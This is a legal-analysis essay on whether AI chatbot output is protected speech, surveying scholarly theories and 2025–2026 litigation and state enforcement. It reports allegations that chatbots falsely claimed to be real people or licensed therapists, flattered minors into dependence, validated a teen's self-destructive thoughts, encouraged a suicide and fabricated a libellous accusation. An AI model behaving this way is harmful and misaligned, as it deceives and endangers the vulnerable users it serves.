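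The teenager's rights can support a First Amendment claim to the romantic scene, even though the company's could not. He asked for the scene and wrote half of it, so he can claim to be both its reader and one of its authors. He has no First Amendment claim against the company's refusal, because the amendment doesn't oblige a private company to talk to him.

His age weakens the claim but does not defeat it. *Erznoznik* gave minors "a significant measure" of protection, and a scene with no sexual content is outside the *Ginsberg* exception. However, the magazines, films and games in the Court's cases on minors were all made by people. A court would have to combine the rule that minors may receive protected speech with the rule that listeners may hear a speaker who has no rights, and neither was designed for that situation.

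### Words that nobody chose

Other scholars deny that the output is anyone's protected speech. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, groups their arguments as the "no-speech position". These scholars start from the same fact, that no person knows what a model's output will be while the model is generating it, but they argue differently from that fact to the conclusion.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made an early version of the argument in a 2022 essay, *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*. He describes a continuum that starts with programs whose words the programmer chooses. Further along, the programmer has so little to do with the words that they are "no longer attributable to the coders". But Salib notes that Lessig expected an unthinking application of existing doctrine to protect AI output, and gave this as a reason to rethink the doctrine. Lessig's essay therefore better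 supports changing the law than a claim about what the law already is.

Salib argues by elimination. AI systems have no constitutional rights, so the output can't be their protected speech. It isn't the maker's or the user's speech because neither communicates their own thoughts through it. It isn't the company's either, because corporations have speech rights only to protect the people who act through them. He wants this result largely because of catastrophic risks. A law against helping people make chemical weapons may need to restrict somewhat less dangerous answers as a safety margin, and strict scrutiny leaves little room for that. His theory has a drawback, though. The visa law in *Kleindienst* survived even though it singled out advocates of communism. If courts applied the same lenient test to chatbots, it might not stop a legislature from targeting a political view it could describe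 as dangerous.

Austin and Levy (2025) offer a more exact rule in *Speech Certainty*. They argue that words count as speech only if the speaker can identify them with certainty at the moment of speaking. A student who wore a black armband to protest against the Vietnam War knew what she was wearing. A bookseller who may not know what is in every book still knows which books he put on the shelf. Traditional software meets this standard because a programmer writes its rules. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data and makes predictions that are sometimes wrong, so a platform that uses one to remove hate speech will inevitably publish some hate speech without knowing when or where. Austin and Levy conclude that a machine-learning system's output isn't the programmer's speech.

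They saw an opportunity in *Moody* because the Supreme Court had protected the feeds only on the record before it. They predicted that better evidence about machine learning would show that such output doesn't qualify for protection. In the Florida case, Hinkle reached the opposite conclusion on a fuller record. He knew that algorithms organised much of the content, but considered it enough that human standards influenced the result. Other judges could disagree with him, but the theory would remove protection from many of the feeds that *Moody* described as expressive, and a lower court would need a good reason to do that.

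The role-play example shows another difficulty. Suppose the company enforces its policy with a list of forbidden words and a stock refusal that an employee wrote. Austin and Levy would presumably protect that refusal, because the company knows exactly what it says. If the model instead composes a more tactful refusal under the same policy, that refusal is not protected, even though the company has made the same decision and the model's wording is probably better for the teenager. The romantic scene would not be protected as the company's speech in either case.

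*Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'* (Moses 2026) argues that the theory is needlessly complicated. In Moses's view, machine output lacks protection when the model generates it, simply because the model isn't human. He adds that the Supreme Court has never protected nonhuman speech "absent some connection to a user or receiver". This is a large concession, because every conversation with a chatbot has a user.

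Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would let judges decide each case on its evidence. They would ask what share of the training data came from people, whether the system operates independently of human instructions, and how much prompts affect the results. He believes the output of current chatbots is still connected to human speakers. His questions about instructions and prompts are useful, and would favour both the company and the teenager in the example. The question about training data seems less helpful, since a model could learn entirely from human writing and still produce something that nobody meant to say.

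### Sunstein and the California committee

Sunstein argues that a law restricting AI can violate people's First Amendment rights even though AI itself has none. He writes that AI has no more such rights than a toaster, and cites a 1983 case in which a federal appeals court rejected the idea that Blackie the Talking Cat had any. If Congress barred AI from criticising the president, the law would be unconstitutional because it would violate the rights of people who use AI. A ban on AI discussing foreign policy would be presumptively unconstitutional for the same reason, as long as people are "relevantly engaged" with the AI. Speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as libel or false advertising, remains unprotected when a machine produces it.

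This is close to the argument Volokh and colleagues make about listeners, and both are weakened by the fact that the professors in *Kleindienst* lost. Sunstein also says it is unsettled whether people have a right to hear from AI at all. If his approach is right, a ban on romantic role-play restricts what the teenager may read because of its subject, and the state would have to meet strict scrutiny. The refusal doesn't raise this problem because no government ordered it.

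The staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used Sunstein's article to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their July 2026 analysis of SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law, they argued that a corporation has speech rights because it passes on a message that people have already defined, whereas an advanced AI system has no such message and generates its text one token at a time. They drew on Barrett's doubt, Lessig's continuum and the distinction between traditional code and machine learning. They acknowledged that a model might serve as a conduit for people who carefully craft its output to reflect their own views. But they took the position, quoting Sunstein, that until an authoritative court says otherwise, the First Amendment lets the government stop an AI that is "operating on its own".

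The best reply to the staff's reading of the sentence is the rest of Sunstein's article. The sentence appears at the end, after a passage about AI that produces unprotected speech and whose output can't be traced to anyone's deliberate decision. Earlier, he explains at length why content-based bans are presumptively invalid when people are engaging with the AI. Under the staff's reading, the government could ban chatbots from criticising the president, a power Sunstein calls "abhorrent".

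A teenager talking with a chatbot chooses the subject and responds to every line, so the chatbot is not acting on its own in any ordinary sense. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* gives a better example of a machine acting alone, in which a hypothetical inventor tells an AI system to bring down every politician who wants to regulate AI and leaves it to choose the targets, write the messages and post them. Even then, voters might claim a right to read the posts.

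The staff also doubted that a child's right to information extends to text from a machine "calibrated to predict the next most likely token that will keep the child engaged". Some companies may tune their products this way, but that doesn't distinguish chatbots from much of the entertainment that the First Amendment already protects. The staff could cite one ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal judge was not prepared, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes that ruling as "in the teeth of law and logic".

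Their last argument doesn't depend on any theory about machines. The bill, they wrote, generally covered a narrow range of "abhorrent content" that would probably make an adult criminally or civilly liable for saying it to a child. Where that is true, the state has a strong position even if output is speech, because a chatbot can't have more freedom than a person would. But the bill also restricted excessive flattery and discouraging a child from taking breaks. An adult usually isn't liable for flattering a teenager or urging him to keep playing. To defend those restrictions, California would have to persuade a court either that they don't affect anyone's speech rights or that they pass the test for rules that do.

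## Courts meet AI output: injury suits and state enforcement, 2025 to 2026

The ruling the California committee staff cited arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida. In April 2023 he began using Character.AI, a Character Technologies app with chatbots that play characters. He talked mostly with ones based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and asked the chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen what she would think if he came home to her right now. The chatbot encouraged him to, and moments later he killed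 himself.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both founders had earlier worked on a chatbot model. Her claims included that the app was a defective product, that the company had failed to warn parents about the app's dangers, and that it had deceived users. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the claims go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). The main exception was a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which she dismissed partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

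### What Conway decided about speech

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Character Technologies told the court that liability would "violate the rights of millions of C.AI users", according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. People in court can ordinarily assert only their own rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers whose customers would lose access to something. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men it couldn't serve. Conway considered Character Technologies' position similar. This part of the order helps AI companies because their users' claim is often stronger than their own.

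The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its chatbots to video game characters and people on social media, since the Supreme Court had protected games in *Brown* and feeds in *Moody*. Conway replied that what matters is *how* a chatbot resembles those media, and that the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She thought the output looked more like Justice Barrett's example in *Moody* of a platform that lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage".

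Conway decided only that the defendants hadn't yet shown that the chatbot's output is protected, and they could have tried again once both sides had gathered evidence. Many people have since misreported this as a ruling that chatbots are unprotected. The law firm Akin put the headline *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) above an accurate summary. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), an Associated Press story, was more careful and added "at least for now". Conway noted in a footnote that the chatbot has no rights of its own, but that didn't settle the case, because the defence relied on the rights of the people using it.

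### Defects in the app and ideas in the conversation

Florida holds the maker of a defective product liable even if it wasn't careless. Courts generally don't treat words, images or ideas as products, so Garcia's claim had to rest on a defect in something else. Conway drew on a Florida ruling about Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver had blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the judge treated the app as a product because the complaint wasn't about any idea the app expressed. Conway likewise held that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

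Some of Garcia's allegations are easy to classify as design or content. The allegations that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and didn't let them exclude indecent content concern design, while those about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concern content.

The chatbots' human mannerisms are harder to classify as design or speech. The chatbots stuttered as if nervous, wrote "Uhm", displayed dots as if someone were typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Conway counted these mannerisms as design. That seems right for the typing dots, which appear regardless of the message that follows. But a stutter is part of the text, as it is when a novelist writes dialogue for a character who stutters.

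Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". If that is enough, a plaintiff can turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint about design, because everything a chatbot says depends on how the app was built. A narrower reading would limit the company's liability to harm that a missing safeguard caused, whatever the chatbot said. A jury would struggle to apply that reading in this case, because an age check would have protected Sewell mainly by keeping him away from the conversations.

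Two other claims depended directly on the chatbots' words. Garcia alleged that the company had deceived users by promoting characters who said they were real people or licensed therapists. She also relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. Conway let both claims proceed. Even if output is speech, the state could fairly argue that it may punish a false claim to hold a therapist's licence. For the sexual conversations, the question would be whether they were obscene for minors under *Ginsberg*, which Conway didn't address.

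### The attempt to appeal

A defendant usually can't appeal right away when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, but the judge can allow it if resolving a debatable legal question might end the case much sooner. Character Technologies asked Judge Conway for permission to appeal, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). On its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and warns that without an immediate appeal, the order could stand for years before a higher court reviewed it. Conway denied the request, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reports. In a joint brief, EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology accepted that states can regulate chatbots as long as they tailor the rules to the harm.

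Clay Calvert, who writes on media law for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, made the most precise criticism in its *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). Barrett's doubt concerned editors' rights, but Conway had just held that the rights at stake in *Garcia* belonged to users. A reader's right to receive a sentence has little to do with whether an engineer chose it. Calvert would have applied *Brown* directly, because the chatbots communicate ideas through characters and dialogue.

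Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain and her allies praised the order as "thoughtful and nuanced" in the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. A stronger defence of the order is that the companies wanted Conway to reject every claim, including those about age checks, before anyone had produced evidence on how the chatbots worked. The Supreme Court had sent *Moody* back partly because lower courts knew too little about the services involved. Even so, it is unclear what evidence Conway was waiting for. Testimony about training might show whether the company was expressing anything, but it would not change the fact that Sewell understood the chatbot's sentences.

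In a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the order would encourage more suits, though early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that news broke in January 2026 that Character Technologies, its founders and Google were likely to settle with Garcia and other families. If the case settles, no appeals court will review the order, which other judges may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

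### Suits over books, songs and games

Conway was writing against a long line of decisions in favour of publishers, musicians and game makers. Families had blamed many kinds of media for violence and suicide:

- In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a 15-year-old who had killed an elderly neighbour sued three television networks, along with his parents, for addicting him to violent programmes.
- In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne sued the singer and his record company.
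- In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide.
- In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), the family of a murdered Texas state trooper blamed an album by Tupac Shakur.
- In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls who died in a school shooting in Kentucky sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old killer had used.
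- In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother blamed *Mortal Kombat* after another child stabbed her son to death.

The plaintiffs lost all six cases, some of them under ordinary injury law. The appeals court in *James* held that the companies couldn't have foreseen that a boy would respond to games and films by shooting his classmates, so they owed the victims no duty of care. It also refused to treat the ideas in a game as a product. In *McCollum*, the California court relied on the First Amendment as well. It held that Osbourne's songs would lose protection only if they amounted to incitement, and that no reasonable listener would take a lyric about suicide as an order.

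Publishers have generally escaped liability even for factual errors. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had no duty to check the book, even though two people who relied on it needed liver transplants. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It suggested software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

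Plaintiffs have won a few cases. A California radio station offered prizes to listeners who found a travelling disc jockey first, and it had to pay damages after two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it meant to help criminals.

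Character Technologies can reasonably claim that most of this reasoning protects it. Its chatbots tell stories, and *Brown* rejected the argument that a story loses protection because the audience takes part. Large damages over one tragic conversation would also lead the company to change the chatbots for everyone, including adults who enjoy dark fiction.

The reasoning about foreseeability fits chatbots less well. Osbourne recorded one song for everybody without knowing who was listening, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one person, who may have told it a minute earlier that he is 14 and wants to die. No employee reads that message, but the company can build software that detects it and changes the reply. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough to establish a duty of care, because the defendants had released the app despite knowing its risks and were in a position to control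 them. Garcia alleged, for example, that Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text.

Courts treat a conversation between two people differently from a broadcast. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts rejected a free speech defence and upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who, at 17, had pressed her boyfriend in calls and texts to kill himself. This helps Garcia because the chatbot was also addressing one vulnerable person. But Carter knew what her boyfriend was about to do, and nobody at Character Technologies knew that Sewell was talking to the chatbot that night. The facts therefore fit a claim that the company carelessly failed to build a safeguard better than a claim that it encouraged a suicide.

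### A radio host's libel suit in Georgia

Two days before the *Garcia* order, a Georgia judge decided a libel case about ChatGPT without addressing whether its output is speech. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and it produced a false summary in which the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken ChatGPT's reply as fact. ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the document, OpenAI warned users about errors, and he soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any harm. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice" as well. This required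 evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, and he had none.

The malice requirement comes from the First Amendment, so Cason in effect gave OpenAI a speaker's protection for machine output. Her ruling doesn't contradict Conway's, because Cason had a full set of evidence and nobody needed to argue about whether the reply was speech. A libel suit has to treat it as a statement. An injured family has the opposite incentive and will describe the chatbot as a defective product. AI companies may find it awkward to argue in one court that nobody at the company meant what the chatbot wrote, and in another that the chatbot expresses the company's views.

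Other libel plaintiffs may do better than Walters did. In July 2026, Google failed to win dismissal of a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### The families' suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most self-destructive thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI disputes the cause of his death and points to problems he had before he used ChatGPT. As Calvert reports, OpenAI also says ChatGPT often refused to answer his questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted.

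Those warnings are good evidence that OpenAI took some care. They may also help the parents, because a system that detected the danger more than 100 times could perhaps have ended the conversation or alerted someone. A rule requiring such a step would govern the company's response to a crisis it detects, and would raise fewer free speech problems than a rule about which thoughts a chatbot may validate.

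Many of the California suits against OpenAI now proceed together before one court (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek idea of a flourishing life, came up 32 times in just three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). He believes the conversations convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

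This allegation is hard to frame as a design complaint because it concerns a philosophical idea and its effect on a reader. If a bookshop had sold Mathias a gloomy book about Aristotle, his family would almost certainly lose a suit against the shop. They have a better argument if they can show that ChatGPT kept returning to the idea as he became more distressed, because a book can't adapt to a reader's state of mind.

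Lawyers are also contesting the free speech defence in a case about an adult. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has told the federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Help with planning a specific crime is among the least protected kinds of speech, so OpenAI could lose the constitutional argument there without affecting a case like Mathias Habib's. Apparently no court had ruled on the defence in any of these suits against OpenAI by early December 2026.

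### States sue over promises of safety

State attorneys general have mostly chosen a different legal theory. On 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in state court. He alleges that they marketed Character.AI as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that they collected children's data without parents' consent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), a post on a small news blog, the state alleges that some chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation.

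Bot Mutiny also reports that Character Technologies has since filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue a case enforcing its consumer protection law, but it can't simply collect any money it wins.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits, used the same outside lawyers and copied long passages between complaints. Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and a federal judge sent that case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Nine state courts may therefore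 consider many of the same claims at once.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety it didn't deliver. Bernard and Hendrix describe complaints about OpenAI's age ratings, easily bypassed safeguards, inadequate testing and use of children's data. The states also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

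A deception claim largely avoids the dispute over whether AI output is protected speech. People at OpenAI wrote the company's advertisements and safety promises, and the First Amendment doesn't protect a business that misleads its customers about a product. A state could win even if every word ChatGPT produces is protected, but it would need a promise definite enough to be false. A court can check "We block sexual content for users under 18", but "trustworthy and reliable", which the states also attack, sounds more like ordinary boasting.

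The free speech problem could return when a court chooses a remedy. According to Xinhua, the states want judges to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, in addition to penalties and damages. An order to correct a misleading age rating would be easy to defend, but one to make ChatGPT less agreeable would regulate its replies, and OpenAI could object to that much as it could to a statute. A settlement might avoid the dispute, since a company can agree to limits that a state would have trouble imposing.

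### xAI and Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota prohibits companies from letting users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body part if the original photograph didn't show it. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later.

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He found that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm and that the balance of harms favoured the state. He left the First Amendment question open, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

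On 2 October, four weeks after the refusal, the federal appeals court for the region (the Eighth Circuit) blocked the law while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have found xAI's free speech argument serious, or may simply have disagreed with Frank about the delay.

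xAI's best argument concerns the law's breadth. Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images in 2020 partly because it required intent and a lack of consent. The new law requires neither. As Techdirt points out, its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so a woman who asks Grok to show her in a bikini instead of a sundress could put xAI in breach.

Minnesota says it passed the law to combat a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok. The First Amendment doesn't protect sexual images of real children, and a ban limited to them would be much easier to defend, whether or not a court considers AI output to be speech. The law also covers images of consenting adults, and a court may block the whole ban for that reason.

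## Design codes, personalised feeds and time limits in court, 2022 to 2026

Minnesota's ban on "nudified" images is a content rule, a legal duty that depends on what a service says or shows. Many states have instead tried to protect children with design rules, which govern how a service works, whatever it says. For example, a design rule might limit what a service does with a child's data or how long a child can use it. Legislators hope these rules will avoid the hardest First Amendment questions. The rulings so far concern social media and other websites, but states are now applying similar rules to chatbots. The most detailed rulings come from two long California cases, both called *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

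### The design code and its reports on harm

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. It applies to businesses whose online services people under 18 are likely to use, even if the services aren't meant for them. Judge Milan Smith's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes the duties that NetChoice challenged. A business had to:

- write a report on the risks that its data practices pose to children, and work to reduce them;
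- estimate the ages of child users, or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children;
- follow limits on collecting and using children's personal information;
- avoid using "dark patterns", interfaces that undermine a person's ability to choose freely, to steer children in certain ways;
- enforce its own published policies.

The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

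NetChoice sued before the Act took effect, and in 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked all of it on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court decided *Moody* while California's appeal was pending. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, applied *Moody*'s demanding rule on facial challenges. It kept the injunction against the reports and the provisions tied to them, and lifted the rest.

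The reporting requirement failed because of the topics that the reports had to discuss, which included algorithms, media that plays automatically and harmful content. The judges held that a company couldn't cover these topics without considering content or "proxies for content", and rejected California's argument that the duty concerned data management. A news site, for example, might have had to assess whether its photographs of a war could harm a 12-year-old, and then address any risk it found. Because every covered business had to write a report, the objection applied to all of them, and NetChoice could win without showing how the Act affected each kind of website. The judges also thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters.

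The Act gave companies 90 days to correct a violation after a warning from the attorney general. The court blocked this grace period too, because its wording depended on the reports. NetChoice could now argue that the legislature would never have passed the Act without the grace period, and that the rest of the Act was therefore invalid.

### The second injunction and its partial reversal

Back in Freeman's court, NetChoice attacked the definition that decides which businesses the Act covers. It argued that a company can tell whether children are likely to use its service only by examining its content, which would make the definition content-based and subject every duty in the Act to strict scrutiny. Freeman agreed. In March 2025 she blocked the whole Act again and, as a fallback, separately blocked seven provisions, according to Legal Newsline.

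The Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order on 12 March 2026. The definition lists six signs that children are likely to use a service, and any one of them is enough. Some, such as the presence of games, cartoons or celebrities that appeal to children, may require a company to look at its content. But two others depend only on whether children make up a significant part of the audience, which a company can often learn from data it already has. California pointed out that teenagers can use Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo. If enough of them do, the Act covers those services whatever they publish.

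NetChoice hadn't shown how many businesses of that kind the Act covers, so the court couldn't make the comparison *Moody* requires between applications that might violate the First Amendment and those that don't. Smith didn't decide whether any of the six signs is content-based.

Legislators can still learn from this part of the opinion that a law is easier to defend if it covers any service with a large audience of children. Several trial courts had struck down or blocked laws that applied to sites for social interaction but not to sites for news, shopping or sport. Smith distinguished those laws because they sorted websites by the kind of speech they carried. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, is similarly hopeful about the court's recent decisions. She had filed a brief in support of the Act on behalf of Common Sense Media,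 a children's advocacy group.

However, California won this point mainly because NetChoice lacked evidence, and perhaps nobody could have gathered enough. In the other *Bonta* case, the same court admitted that current doctrine may make the required showing "unrealistic". A law can therefore survive a facial challenge and still be unconstitutional as applied to YouTube.

### What remains of the design code

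After the March 2026 ruling, the Act's main provisions stood as follows.

| Provision | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on risks to children | Blocked since 2023 | They require companies to judge content |
| 90-day grace period | Blocked since 2023 | Its wording depends on the reports |
| The Act as a whole | No longer blocked | NetChoice didn't show the full range of businesses covered |
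| Age estimation | No longer blocked | It may not restrict access to any content |
| Four limits on children's data | Blocked | Vague |
| Dark patterns | Blocked | Vague |
| Enforcing published policies | Unclear | The opinion is inconsistent |

The court is inconsistent about the company's duty to enforce its own policies. In a footnote, it treats Freeman's ruling on that duty as outside the appeal, but its final order lifts her injunction except as it applies to the limits on data and dark patterns.

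The age estimation requirement survived partly because companies can avoid it. A business can instead give all its users the privacy protections meant for children, without restricting what it publishes. Freeman had assumed that companies would need to collect more sensitive information, but California had offered evidence of methods that require none. The estimate must suit the risks of a company's "data management practices". The court left NetChoice one promising argument, that this phrase includes harmful content if it means the same thing here as in the section on reports.

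The limits on data failed for a different reason. Freeman had found that NetChoice was unlikely to win its free speech challenge to them, so the appeal depended on whether a company could understand them. One provision prohibited a company from using a child's personal information in a way it knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The other three restricted profiling children by default, collecting or sharing unnecessary information, and using information for a new purpose. Each allowed the practice if the company had a compelling reason to think it was in the "best interests of children".

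California argued that judges have long applied the "best interests" standard in custody cases. Smith replied that a custody judge hears evidence about one child, but a company would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. For example, a reading app that remembers each pupil's mistakes might help most pupils and humiliate a few, and its designers couldn't learn from family law how to weigh those effects.

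"Materially detrimental" was no clearer. California gave the examples of using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser, or to recommend tobacco or gambling. Smith thought these cases were extreme and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The provision also referred to harm to "a child", so a company with millions of young users might be liable for one child's reaction. Limiting liability to harm that a company had reason to know about didn't solve the problem, because the company still couldn't tell what counted as harm.

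The rule on dark patterns used the same phrase. It prohibited manipulative interfaces that lead children to give up unnecessary personal information, to forgo privacy protections, or to do anything materially detrimental to themselves. Smith's objection applies only to the third, but the injunction covers all three. California could probably save the first two by putting them in a separate provision.

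The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported the Act in court, is optimistic about such repairs. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that the judges objected to certain vague terms and didn't find that the provisions burden speech. It adds that "best interests" appears only in exceptions, which legislators could delete, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid the vague terms.

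EPIC is right about the exceptions, although deleting them would make the limits stricter. "Materially detrimental" is harder to replace. A ban on using a child's data to recommend posts that glorify dieting would be much clearer to companies, but it would depend on the content of the posts. A ban on default profiling avoids both problems because engineers can identify the practice without judging its effects or any content.

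Even the provisions that are no longer blocked may not bind anyone soon. The court sent the case back to Freeman and did not decide whether the Act can survive without its grace period. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the state agreed to pause enforcement temporarily when NetChoice last renewed its challenge, and may do so again.

### Feeds, like counts and private accounts

California described the regulated features much more precisely in SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024. The statute defines an "addictive feed" as one that shows several pieces of media from other users and chooses or ranks them using information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Search results and feeds of accounts the user has asked to follow generally don't count. Companies can't give a minor an addictive feed without a parent's consent.

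Minors' accounts also start with protective settings that a parent can change. A company may not show how many likes a post has, and only people connected to a minor's account can see what the minor posts. Other rules restricted notifications at certain hours and required companies to publish yearly figures on how many minors used their services.

NetChoice challenged the law before Judge Edward Davila. At the end of 2024 he blocked the limits on notifications and the yearly figures, and California didn't appeal that part. NetChoice appealed the rest. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled differently on each of the two settings in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson.

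The rule on like counts barred platforms from showing a minor the number of likes on a post, though they could show the post and presumably mention that other people had reacted to it. Nelson held that the rule was content-based because it suppressed a particular piece of information. It failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged platforms to offer a voluntary setting that hides likes, or taught families how to use one.

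The rule on private accounts survived. It limits who can see a minor's posts but not what the minor can say to connected users, so Nelson applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that teenagers who can't seek the approval of a worldwide audience are likely to spend less time on the app and form weaker habits. He cited no study for this and admitted that the rule was "not perfectly tailored". This reasoning would have been too weak under strict scrutiny, the test that defeated the ban on violent games in *Brown*.

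Nelson also decided, on what he called a close question, that SB 976 as a whole is content-neutral even though it exempts sites where users only buy, sell or review things. The Supreme Court has treated rules about solicitation, meaning requests for business or money, as neutral, and he considered the exemption similar because it covers a type of transaction. The Nebraska law's exemption for sites about careers may look similar to a legislator, but the judge in that case treated careers as a subject and found that the exemption made the law content-based.

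NetChoice's claim that "addictive" is too vague also failed. Nelson agreed that a law that simply banned "addictive" algorithms might be vague, but California's definition describes how a feed selects posts, so nobody has to decide whether a particular child is addicted to it. Companies may face close cases about whether a feed uses only the accounts a person follows, but they know what to look for.

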